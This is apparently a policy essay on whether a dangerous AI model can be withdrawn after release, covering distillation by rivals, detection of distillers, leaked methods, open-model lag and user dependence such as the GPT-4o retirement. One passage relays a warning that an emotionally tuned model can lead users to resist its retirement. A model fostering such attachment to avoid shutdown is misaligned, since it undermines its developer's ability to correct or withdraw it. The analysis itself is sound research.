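AIME and MATH are competition mathematics, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. The large student comes close to its teacher in mathematics but falls further behind in science. The smallest student retains most of the teacher's performance on the easier mathematics, but its GPQA score is not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Mathematics depends more on method, which examples can teach, while science questions also require more facts than a small model can store.

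DeepSeek used four billion tokens, 27 times the most that Gudibande and colleagues used. Its larger students were also bigger than theirs, and R1's answers included their full reasoning. This last difference also limits how far DeepSeek's result applies to Heron. DeepSeek owned the teacher and could read everything it wrote, whereas a company distilling Claude has to get it to produce an imitation of the reasoning that Anthropic hides.

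Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the computing power a laboratory needs several-fold across a broad range of tasks, and by much more if the laboratory cares about only a few. It doubts that this would make up for a tenfold disadvantage. It also warns that distilled models may do better on the tests their developers targeted than in general use. Kratsios conceded in his April memorandum that distilled models do not match the original's full performance (Defense One, 2026).

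Nobody outside the accused companies can measure what they gained from distillation. CNAS explains that a proper test would train the same model with and without the distilled answers, which would require each company's private data and could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. It still infers a large benefit, because otherwise competent firms in a fierce market would be making "a remarkable strategic error". That doesn't follow, because collecting the answers is cheap, and a company would sensibly spend a few million dollars on data that improved its model only a little.

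Lambert is more sceptical. He thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect, while the volume taken by the other two could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training, though he does not consider it crucial to either. Reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final ability, and it requires the student to learn from its own attempts, most of which the developer must generate on its own chips. The strongest model is also often not the best teacher, and researchers building open models have struggled to use the newest ones. His argument fits the published research better than the agencies' term "core" does, though he, like other outsiders, has no access to Moonshot's training data.

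The companies may also differ in how much they need distillation. Interconnected argues that independent Chinese laboratories distil because they lack good data, while those inside large technology groups can get data from the group's other businesses. This may be true, but if the agencies are right, Alibaba distilled despite being one of those large groups.

In Heron's case, this suggests that the rival would end up with a useful but weaker tool. Distillation works best for narrow skills whose results software can check, so the residual access of 0.15 assumed in the first section could easily be higher for a well-equipped laboratory. A criminal group without its own engineers and chips would gain only the answers themselves, unless the laboratory published its student model.

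### Defences and the people they inconvenience

Capping each account's requests does little when the average account sends only 690, so developers look for patterns across accounts. According to CyberInsider, the agencies recommend watching for signs such as heavy traffic on a consumer subscription, new accounts that immediately hit their limits, activity around the clock, and one account used from many internet addresses. A legitimate start-up that opens an account and leaves a coding agent running overnight would also show at least two of these signs.

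Identity checks have the same drawback. Anthropic has tightened them for education accounts, security researchers and start-ups, because distillers most often posed as these users. Genuine students now have to prove more. The large resellers, meanwhile, treat closed accounts as a cost of doing business, and CNAS found that one of them lists closed accounts as an expense.

The agencies' most contentious advice is to give suspected distillers worse answers without telling them, for example by reasoning less deeply or passing their requests to a weaker model. A warning would let them switch accounts, but without one, customers who are wrongly suspected won't know they are getting a worse model than they paid for. Suppose 20,000 of Heron's two million accounts belong to distillers, and a detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. It would flag 18,000 distillers and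 19,800 ordinary customers, so more than half of the people getting worse answers would be innocent. Requiring stronger evidence before flagging an account would spare most of them but miss more distillers. The agencies recommend the method only when the developer is very confident, and say it should tell legitimate safety researchers about any change. They also say that distillers run automatic checks for degraded answers, which ordinary customers such as a hospital's programmers are unlikely to do.

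Closer cooperation between companies would catch more distillers, since one who splits its requests between OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon lets each see only a part. But Amazon promises its cloud customers that model developers won't see their prompts or the replies, and weakening that promise would affect everyone who relies on it. CNAS proposes that companies exchange account details and hashes, which are short codes computed from prompts that reveal a match without revealing the text. Rewording a prompt changes an ordinary hash, so hash matching works best against distillers who don't reword their prompts. Developers are also wary of competition law, and CNAS wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to tell them what they may share.

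A developer could make large-scale copying harder by ending API access and offering its best model only inside its own products. But thousands of firms have built software on these APIs, and Lambert does not expect any leading laboratory to stop selling access soon.

He thinks restricting chip sales would be far more effective than closing distillers' accounts, and Uren calls it the US government's most effective tool. Distillation partly gets around such limits, because the teacher's answers are generated on American servers instead of the distiller's own hardware. But the distiller still needs chips to train the student, even if the teacher has been withdrawn and closing accounts no longer achieves anything.

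## What a release teaches rivals about what is possible

A rival can learn from Heron without sending it any questions. In March, the rival reads that Heron finds security flaws that professional testers had missed, so it knows that current methods and chips are enough to build such a model. By May, it reads that 3,000 firms are paying for the service, which shows that there is a market. The speed and price of Heron's answers, or an engineer's remark at a conference, may also hint at how Heron's maker built it.

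The demonstration effect leaves no copied file or saved answer, so a court would have nothing to order anybody to delete.

### When a rival decides to invest

Suppose a rival is considering a project like Heron. The project would cost C, it would earn V if it worked, and the rival thinks it would work with probability p. The rival goes ahead if

p × V > C

Suppose a project would cost a rival $400 million and be worth $1 billion if it succeeded. Before Heron's release, the rival thinks it has a 30% chance of success, so its expected return is $300 million and it declines to invest. After the release, it raises its estimate to 90%, which brings the expected return to $900 million, and it invests. The rival's decision changes once its estimate passes 40%.

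The rival's p could plausibly jump from 0.3 to 0.9 because it is the product of two probabilities. Before Heron, the rival saw a one-in-three chance that anybody could build such a model with current methods, and a 0.9 chance that its own team would succeed if so. Heron raises the first probability to 1 and leaves the second unchanged. For a company with few chips, whose team would have only a 0.3 chance, p rises from 0.1 to 0.3 and the company still stays out. The effect is therefore strongest on well-equipped rivals who were unsure the goal was reachable.

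News of paying customers raises V, the rival's estimate of what success is worth. If Heron's sales convince the rival that the prize is worth 15, it invests even if p, its estimated chance of success, stays at 0.3, because the expected return of 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 exceeds the cost, C. Hints about the method lower C because the rival wastes less money on approaches that fail.

When Heron's maker shuts the service down on 1 June, the rival's estimated chance of success, p, stays at 0.9, because Heron did work. The rival also keeps the hints, so only V, what it expects to earn if it succeeds, can fall. If a government banned Heron as too dangerous, a rival under the same government might expect to earn 4 instead of 10, and 0.9 × 4 is less than the cost. A rival outside the ban could sell to the 3,000 firms that have just lost their supplier, so its V may rise.

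Heron's maker could have had much the same effect on p by publishing a score on a test that rivals trusted, without releasing anything. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, according to a table by Epoch AI. Cancelling the release in March would not have undone what rivals had learned from the announcement.

An announcement alone is less convincing than a release, because companies exaggerate and outsiders cannot check their claims. It also shows little about demand. Interest in OpenAI's GPT-3 rose sharply only after people with access began posting examples of what it could do, some weeks after the paper describing it came out.

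### The atomic bomb and the Smyth report

The mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in 1950 that the most important thing anyone could make public about atomic explosives was that they exist. He thought that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is already about halfway to finding it.

The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Six days later it published the Smyth report, in which the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth described how the wartime project had produced uranium-235 and plutonium. The report left out implosion, the technique that set off the plutonium bomb. The historian David Holloway writes in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union translated the report and printed 30,000 copies. On 20 August Stalin put the Soviet bomb project under a committee led by his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, and four years later the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

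Soviet physicists had been working on a bomb since 1943, and spies such as Klaus Fuchs had passed on much of the American design before Hiroshima, so the bombing is not a clean case of demonstration. Holloway thinks that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Hiroshima brought the project higher priority and more money, and within two weeks a modest effort became one of the state's most urgent. The Smyth report then gave ordinary Soviet engineers, who had no access to the spies' material, an outline of which methods had worked.

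### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages. In August 2019, three months before OpenAI published the weights of the largest version, two graduate students at Brown University published their own model of the same size. They worked from OpenAI's published description and used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing to train it.

GPT-3, which followed in May 2020, was much more expensive to copy. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies that Ben Cottier completed in 2022, reports that DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months of GPT-3's release. Meta published OPT-175B, the first successful deliberate replica, after 23 months. EleutherAI also tried to replicate GPT-3 but failed.

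Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the factor that most sped up these projects, ahead of donated computing power and free software for training large models. He found that DeepMind and Google already had the chips, data and engineers, but hadn't realized how useful such models would be or how predictably they would improve with size. For most others, the main obstacle was computing power. In terms of the model above, GPT-3 removed the doubt holding back the two large laboratories, whereas EleutherAI was already convinced but couldn't get enough chips.

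The time GPT-3 saved its rivals is harder to estimate. Cottier estimates that if OpenAI had not published its papers, another group would have built a model as capable, or discovered the scaling laws behind it, about six months later. His 90% range runs from one month to 18 months.

### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely used model to reason at length before answering. Four months later DeepSeek published R1. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on a set of unusual programming tasks, calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model, though it did not fully catch up. The same analysis finds that open models had needed more than a year to match GPT-4.

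Cost probably explains part of the difference. Matching GPT-4 took a huge new training run, while a laboratory that already had a good model could teach it to reason with a comparatively cheap extra stage of training. When C is small, even a modest rise in p is enough to justify a project. o1 was also unusually informative, because anyone could see that it took longer over hard questions and did better on them, and OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning.

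DeepSeek's paper on R1 credits o1 with introducing this approach. But DeepSeek had already used reinforcement learning to improve a mathematics model by February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. So o1 may mostly have shown DeepSeek that a method it already had was worth much more effort. Distillation may also explain some of DeepSeek's speed.

### After Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Like its successor, Mythos 5, it went only to selected partners. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. The UK AI Security Institute counts both among the largest jumps in cyber ability since it began testing in 2023. According to Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance between AI safety narratives and measured performance*, which relays an Ars Technica report, the similar results suggest that top models were reaching these abilities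 together. That is more likely than imitation, because OpenAI could not have planned, trained and tested GPT-5.5 in the few weeks after Anthropic's announcement.

Developers of open models took longer. In July, a joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found Moonshot's Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the newest frontier models on cyber tasks. One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. The leading US models averaged about 76% on it, and Kimi K3 was far behind, The Decoder reports.

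By late October the gap had narrowed for at least one dangerous skill. Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* describes an experiment with GLM-5.3, an open model from Z.AI. Firefox's developers make fixes for flaws in the browser public before users receive the update. For six Firefox releases, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks that needed one click from the victim, at roughly $1,000 each.

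Z.AI and Moonshot might have worked just as hard on cyber skills if Anthropic had kept quiet. Their plans and budgets from the spring would help settle this, but they are private.

### How methods leak

Heron's maker can lock its weights in a few buildings, but its staff still know the ideas behind them when they leave work. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier work on weights to these ideas, defined as techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Drawing on a workshop with 20 experts, it lists 44 ways an outsider could obtain them. Six were not on the earlier list, including coaxing information out of employees, learning from people who have left, and reading a screen over somebody's shoulder.

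The experts thought even amateurs could exploit several of the 44 risks, including the one from former employees. Some of the most valuable ideas are very small. Participants said someone could give away the attention mechanism, the central idea in today's language models, in an overheard phone call.

Releasing a model mainly exposes ideas that show in its behaviour. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the concept of a reasoning model as an example that outsiders notice easily, while a subtle training trick may leave no visible trace. Rivals can also infer part of a model's design from its test results, its outputs and how quickly it answers. If Heron's maker withdraws the model, rivals can no longer take new measurements. The engineer who leaves for a competitor in August takes the training trick along, whether or not Heron is still in service or was ever released.

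A rival can use a stolen idea to improve every model it trains afterwards, whereas stolen weights give it only one model. The idea is worth much less to a rival without chips and engineers. The advantage also ends once others discover the idea independently, which takes only weeks for some ideas and may take years for others.

The report's main proposed defence is to divide research into compartments, so that few people know a complete method. At the highest of its five security levels, researchers could not work remotely, would face travel restrictions and might live on site. These measures would slow a company's own research as well as its rivals' spying. Experts at the workshop disagreed about whether the protection was worth the slower research.

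### How far behind open models are

How soon a rival's model could replace a withdrawn one depends partly on how closely rivals follow the leader. Most measurements of this gap compare open-weight models with the best closed ones. They reflect the combined effect of all the ways rivals catch up, including distillation, leaked methods and their own research, so none of them isolates how much rivals gain from seeing what is possible.

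Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The average gap was four months, or eight points on the index. Because scores are uncertain, the researchers recalculated the index many times from resampled data and counted an open model as level if it scored higher at least 5% of the time, which is a generous test. When they required the open model's main score to be higher, the gap grew to six months.

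For someone withdrawing a particular model, even six months can underestimate how long open models take to match it. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025 and scored 150.0. The open model Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in January, and Kimi K2.6 passed GPT-5 on 20 April 2026 with 151.6, more than eight months after GPT-5's release. Epoch's method gives a smaller gap because it counts from the last day GPT-5's score was the highest, which was in November.

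The UK AI Security Institute's estimate covers only computer security. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the institute published in July 2026, reports results on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it.

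The institute also ran the models through a simulated attack on a company network with no active defenders. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse than a model that was already behind the frontier seven months earlier. The institute considers this weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer simulations than tasks, though an attacker would care more about the whole operation than about one step. In 2025 the institute had measured gaps of six to ten months.

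| Source and date | What it compares | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index since January 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attack | almost 7 months for the best open model |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Judging furniture assembly from photographs | about 7 months |
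| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

The general index probably understates the gap. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and that companies with closed models do not always release their best ones. The institute's estimate slightly overstates the gap, because the institute made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models. The institute also warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

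A model can match another's scores without being an adequate substitute for it. In the industry newsletter article *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, despite the excitement about it. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, by contrast, can do many of the coding jobs that earn Anthropic its revenue.

### How soon a closed rival takes the lead

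Most of Heron's customers don't need an open model and would simply switch to another company's service. Epoch AI's table of scores shows how quickly one company's best model has overtaken another's:

| Leading model | Released | Score | First higher score from another company | Days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google), 153.5 | 103 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), 153.7 | 23 |
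| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 11 December 2025 | 154.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic), 155.3 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google), 156.6 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 19 February 2026 | 156.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI), 157.7 | 14 |

The average lead is 42 days. Several of these leads are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, so the companies were often practically level, and a customer who lost one model could have found another nearly as good the same day. OpenAI then held the lead from 5 March until at least late May. Heron's advantage is in one field, and a lead in one field can last longer than a lead on a general index.

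### Would rivals have arrived anyway?

Google overtook OpenAI two weeks after GPT-5.3 Codex came out. A frontier model takes longer than that to build, so Google's must have been nearly finished already. If most rivals are in that position, they learn little from a release that they were not about to find out themselves, and a company that holds a model back for fear of inspiring others loses the model's revenue and gains almost nothing.

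The investment model can show how much this objection takes away. Cottier estimates that the computing for GPT-3 cost $49 million in all and that for OPT-175B, two years later, $6 million. Both figures are rough, but they amount to the cost halving about every eight months. If the cost of a Heron-like project falls at that rate, the hesitant rival will eventually invest without any demonstration. The demonstration brings its decision forward by

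months = 8 × log₂(C / (p × V))

where p is the rival's estimate before it hears of Heron. With p at 0.3 that is 8 × log₂(4/3), or 3.3 months. With p at 0.1 it is 16 months. A rival that already put p above 0.4 would have invested regardless, and the demonstration changes nothing. The objection is therefore right about advances that everyone expects and much weaker for surprises. It is also somewhat weaker than the formula implies, because part of the fall in costs came from published methods and free software, which GPT-3's success encouraged.

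Better evidence would come from the dates of rivals' decisions. If a laboratory ordered chips or began a training run before the announcement, the announcement did not cause that decision. Testimony can also help. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, recalled that colleagues had begun scaling up language models before GPT-3 appeared, but GPT-3 added "an organizational push". By his account, the release influenced work that was already under way.

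Delays between finishing a model and announcing it offer another way to test whether the announcement influences rivals. Cottier thinks OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for about four months and DeepMind the Gopher paper for about nine. Rivals making the same discoveries independently would have kept to their own schedules during those months. If their spending on large models jumped only after publication, the news probably caused it. To check, an investigator would need several companies' internal budgets and would have to rule out leaks, since researchers at competing laboratories talk to each other and change jobs.

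## Dependence of users, firms and public services

Even if nobody could steal or copy Heron, switching it off on 1 June would be hard, because 3,000 firms and two million people have arranged their work around it. Many people could be in this position. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes that ChatGPT reached hundreds of millions of weekly users within three years of its launch in November 2022, and cites a 2024 Microsoft survey which suggests that three quarters of knowledge workers used language models at work. These figures measure use, and many users do not depend on the models. Someone who asks for a recipe once a week could lose the model without much trouble, but a firm whose product sends it 40,000 requests a day could not.

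### How people come to depend on a model

The software firm that built its product on Heron wrote long prompts for it and adjusted them until the answers had the right format. A rival's model may find flaws just as well but put the line number in a different place, or add a sentence that the firm's program cannot read. The firm would have to rewrite its prompts and repeat its tests before it could trust the replacement.

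Developers reduce this problem by selling fixed, dated versions of a model, but they don't do so for every version. Yiwen Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, points out that in February 2026 OpenAI removed from its API the continually updated GPT-4o that matched the one in ChatGPT. The newest dated version still on sale was from November 2024, so a firm that had tuned its prompts to the later model could not get it back.

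Staff change their habits too. Oh and colleagues asked ten frequent users in South Korea, six of them students, to work without language models for four days and note in a diary when they wanted one. Some postponed tasks until the study ended, and others gave them up. All ten thought that using the models had held back their skills, and a junior programmer called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug". One student would not have taken part if a coding assignment had been due that week, so the study probably missed some of the work that would have suffered most. But the researchers chose people whose questionnaire scores indicated dependence, and typical users may cope better.

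In a larger workplace, by contrast, using an AI assistant seems to have improved workers' own skills. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) reports that, among 5,172 customer-support agents, the assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average. When it broke down, agents who had used it still outperformed those who never had, according to NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI*, apparently because they had learned good answers from its suggestions. The hospital programmers who let Heron check their code are less likely to learn this way, because they have stopped practising the task they would have to take over.

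The developer comes to depend on its customers as well. If each of Heron's 3,000 firms pays $5,000 a month, the company collects $15 million a month, and it will have hired staff and rented chips expecting that income to continue. Its customers are also political allies, because a firm whose product fails without Heron has good reason to lobby or go to court, as Legion did when it lost access to Fable 5 under the government's order.

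### When a customer switches

Economists call the expense of changing suppliers a switching cost. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) explains that switching costs can tie customers to a supplier even after a rival becomes more efficient, and that they let the supplier profit from those customers. Suppliers therefore compete hard for new customers, for example with introductory offers.

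A customer who is free to choose will switch only if

monthly gain from the rival × months of use > switching cost

Suppose that moving to another model costs the software firm $20,000, as in the first section, and that the firm plans two years ahead. If a rival as good as Heron charges $600 a month less, switching would save the firm $14,400 over 24 months. This is less than the cost of moving, so the firm stays with Heron. Heron's maker could charge up to $833 a month more than the rival before the firm had a reason to leave.

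If Heron's maker withdraws the model, the firm has to move anyway, and it loses

loss = switching cost − monthly gain from the rival × months of use

That comes to $5,600, because the rival's lower price offsets most of the cost of moving. If the best substitute is instead worse than Heron, and the difference costs the firm $3,000 a month, the loss over two years reaches $92,000. If an equally good model appears after three months, the loss falls to $29,000, plus the cost of moving a second time. The loss from a withdrawal therefore depends heavily on how good the next-best model is and how soon a better one arrives.

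### Collingridge's dilemma

Switching costs build up while the developer is still learning what its model does. The British scholar David Collingridge described this as a general problem of technology in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily but don't yet know which harms to prevent. By the time the harms are plain, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the motor car. Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads.

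If firms adopted Heron at a steady pace, about 230 would be using it after a week, and moving them all to another model would cost $4.6 million. After three months, moving all the firms then using it would cost $60 million. The company heard about the payroll theft on 1 June, when the higher figure applied.

Collingridge doubted that better forecasting could solve the problem, and recommended choosing technologies that stay easy to correct. Heron's customers could follow this advice by testing a second model in advance and writing prompts that work with both. Keeping a substitute ready costs money every month, and they may never need it, so many firms will probably not do it unless a regulator or a large client insists.

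### The removal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 it launched GPT-5 as the new default and removed GPT-4o for most users. Within hours, people were protesting on social media under the hashtag #keep4o.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the backlash over the loss of GPT-4o. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work. One person who had used it as a partner in a creative business called losing it without notice "a huge blow". Others objected mainly to having the choice made for them. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show why some people were angry but not how many users felt the same.

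Within 24 hours, OpenAI reversed its decision and brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026). OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming, and had preferred the old model's warmth. Even so, the head of ChatGPT confirmed in September that the service could switch a sensitive or emotional conversation to another model, whichever one the user had picked.

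On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said that it had given its newer models more personality in response to complaints, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That percentage understates the remaining demand, because only paying subscribers could choose an older model. If ChatGPT had 300 million daily users, 0.1% would be 300,000 people.

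Yiwen Wu collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that the protest peaked around the February retirement. This time OpenAI did not bring the model back to ChatGPT. The August protest was smaller, but users had had no time to adjust. By February they had had six months, most had moved to newer models, and OpenAI stood to lose less business.

Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a relationship with the model, and 28% mentioned the lack of an equivalent. The percentages are approximate because Wu used a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, to sort the posts and reports only preliminary checks of its accuracy. They still suggest that a substitute with better test scores would not have satisfied many of these people.

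This kind of attachment can make it harder to withdraw a model for safety reasons. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) relays one researcher's warning that a model tuned to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. This can happen even if the model is not trying to survive, because it is enough that its developer trained it to give answers people like. In August, customers won back GPT-4o, even though OpenAI had listed less unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over that model when it released GPT-5.

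### What notice periods reveal

Software companies usually give notice before removing a feature so that customers have time to prepare. The length of this notice roughly indicates how disruptive the company expects the removal to be, but it also depends on what the contract requires and how much the company wants to keep the customer.

OpenAI announced in November 2025 that it would retire GPT-5 from ChatGPT in three months, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). GPT-4o's users got 15 days' notice. Large organisations can keep some older models for a limited period while they adapt, using a setting described in OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

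OpenAI's break with Cursor, a popular tool for programmers, shows that a developer may be slow to cut off even a customer it no longer trusts. SpaceX, Elon Musk's company, agreed to buy the firm behind Cursor for $60 billion in June 2026 and completed the purchase in August, according to Shah and Kalia (2026). On 28 August OpenAI said it would stop supplying Cursor because other companies owned by Musk had broken its terms. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI proposed to end access on 12 November, 76 days after the announcement, and described this as the longest notice the contract provided for. Cursor would get no new OpenAI models in the meantime.

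OpenAI may have had commercial as well as safety motives, since it sells a competing tool, Codex. The cut-off was far from total because programmers can still use OpenAI's models inside Cursor through their own OpenAI accounts, as IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) explains.

| Withdrawal | Notice | What customers could still use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o from ChatGPT, August 2025 | None | GPT-5, then GPT-4o again for subscribers |
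| Fable 5, June 2026 | None | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| GPT-4o from ChatGPT, February 2026 | 15 days | Newer models, and dated versions of GPT-4o through the API |
| OpenAI's models from Cursor, November 2026 (proposed) | 76 days | OpenAI's models through the programmer's own account |
| GPT-5 from ChatGPT, February 2026 | 3 months | Newer models, and GPT-5 through the API |

A developer that withdraws a model because it is dangerous can hardly give three months' notice, since criminals could keep using the model during that time. Suppose the software firm's Heron-based product brings in $4,000 a day, and moving it to another model takes ten working days and costs $20,000. With notice, the firm can prepare the replacement while the old product keeps running, so it pays only for the move. Without notice, it also loses $40,000 in sales, which triples its cost to $60,000.

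### Outages and bans

Researchers can use AI outages to measure what people lose when a model becomes unavailable without warning. Wenbin Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compared a registry of these outages with records of automated trading on Ethereum, a public blockchain. Traders write programs, publish them on the blockchain and leave them to run. Wu estimates that when OpenAI's or Anthropic's services fail for eight hours, the number of traders publishing a new program that day drops to 67% of its usual level. Two days later it is still at 66%, probably because the outage also interrupted programs at an earlier stage of development.

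Much of this work is only delayed. The estimate for the third day is 23% above normal, although that could be chance. Over all four days, about 15% fewer traders publish a program, but the range of uncertainty around that figure extends almost to zero.

Trading programs that were already running carried on as usual, because they must act within milliseconds and so don't use language models, which take seconds to reply. Software that a model helped to write also keeps working after the model is withdrawn. But a firm's product that sends its requests to Heron would fail within minutes.

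Wu could not observe whether traders turned to another company's model during an outage. The fall in new programs suggests that many did not. But people can reasonably wait out an eight-hour outage, and they would have much more reason to switch if the model were withdrawn permanently.

A longer test came in Italy, where OpenAI blocked ChatGPT from 31 March to 28 April 2023 after the country's data protection authority objected to how the company handled personal data. Three studies used records from the code-sharing site GitHub to measure how the block affected programmers' work, and their findings conflict.

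Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared GitHub programmers in Italy with others in Austria and France after Italy banned ChatGPT. Among Italian programmers who listed an employer, the share publishing a finished version of some software on a given day fell by about half, from roughly 2.4% to 1.2%, for two business days and then recovered. Their overall activity on GitHub did not measurably change.

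*Beyond Code* (2025) compares Italy with France and Portugal over all four weeks of the ban, measuring output by the number of new projects, changes to code and proposed changes. Output fell by 6.4% overall and by 15.2% among the quarter of programmers who had joined GitHub most recently, whose output had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended. More experienced programmers showed no significant change. But *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) reports no significant overall effect on output, and finds that less experienced programmers became more productive during the ban.

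The studies measure different things, and more changes to code do not necessarily mean better software. Together, they suggest that losing ChatGPT four months after its launch did limited harm to programmers as a group, but they do not show whether beginners lost or gained. They are a poor guide to what a ban would do today, because in 2023 people pasted fragments of code into a chat window, while many now have agents that write whole programs.

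Kreitmeir and Raschky also found that Italians quickly turned to tools that hide a user's location. These tools worked because OpenAI still served users in other countries. They would not help if the developer shut the model down worldwide.

### Losing one model or all of them

Programmers who lose one model today can usually switch to one of several others. The Italian case was unusual because the ban came close to removing the whole class of models at once. *Beyond Code* argues that Italians had no other general chatbot to turn to, though Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, was already in preview. Oh and colleagues deliberately removed the whole class for four days. One of their participants normally went from ChatGPT to a competitor, Grok, for a second opinion, to avoid bothering other people. Without the models, some participants asked their own colleagues instead,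 and two found them more helpful than the models.

Most work depends on a particular model only until a similar one replaces it, which usually takes weeks at most, judging by the previous section's figures. People who are personally attached to a model are an exception, because even a more capable replacement may feel like a stranger to them. Heron's customers are another, because they would have no substitute for its skill at finding flaws until a rival matched it.

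A government might order a whole class of models withdrawn if every leading model turned out to share the same dangerous ability. Customers could not then move to a competitor, and the only substitute would be people doing the work by hand. The hospital could manage this if it still had enough programmers who knew how to check code. If it had cut its staff because Heron did the checking, it would need months to hire and train replacements. Models running on customers' own machines, including open ones built into products, would reduce the disruption, but only because an order to switch them off is so hard to enforce.

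### Expensive or impossible

Dependence makes a model harder to withdraw, whereas a published or stolen copy makes withdrawal impossible. OpenAI retired GPT-4o despite the largest protest of the campaign, and Anthropic took Fable 5 away from its users in one evening. A developer can also reduce dependence after release by giving notice and improving the substitutes, but it has no comparable way to deal with copies of a file. This difference is one objection to counting dependence among these routes.

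But a decision-maker who compares costs may find that expensive is enough. Using the measures from the first section, a withdrawal is worth its cost only if

monthly harm × replacement time × (1 − residual access) > withdrawal cost

Suppose that criminals using Heron cause $10 million of damage a month. Suppose also that others will offer an equivalent model in three months, and that until then outsiders would keep 15% of Heron's ability even if it were withdrawn. Withdrawing Heron would then prevent $25.5 million of damage (10 × 3 × 0.85) and cost $75 million, so a company that counted everybody's losses would leave it running. A week after release, withdrawal would have cost about $6 million, and the same calculation would have favoured it.

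A great enough danger outweighs the losses from a shutdown. If Heron could help somebody start an epidemic, for example, $75 million would be a small price for shutting it down. Dependence therefore matters most when the harm is moderate, spread over many victims or still in dispute, because the losses from a shutdown are immediate and the customers who bear them are easy to identify. People whose records will be stolen next month don't know it yet, so they can't lobby for a shutdown.

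The narrower corrections described earlier, such as blocking only security work, make a withdrawal less disruptive, but each leaves the model running somewhere, where an insider or intruder could still misuse it.

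## Staged release and what each step gives away

A developer that doubts it could take a model back can release it in steps and decide before each one whether to continue. Heron's maker could have sold the model to 50 vetted firms in March and waited until June to offer it to anyone else. On the invented figures in the first section, stopping before June would have cost $1 million, instead of $75 million after a full release. But the company would have to be willing to stop, and stopping would protect people only if the 50 firms had kept the model to themselves.

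### Three ways to divide a release

The simplest way to stage a release is to add users in steps, for example from 50 firms to 200 and then to the public. Each new user may misuse the model or share access to it, and will lose something if the developer withdraws the model.

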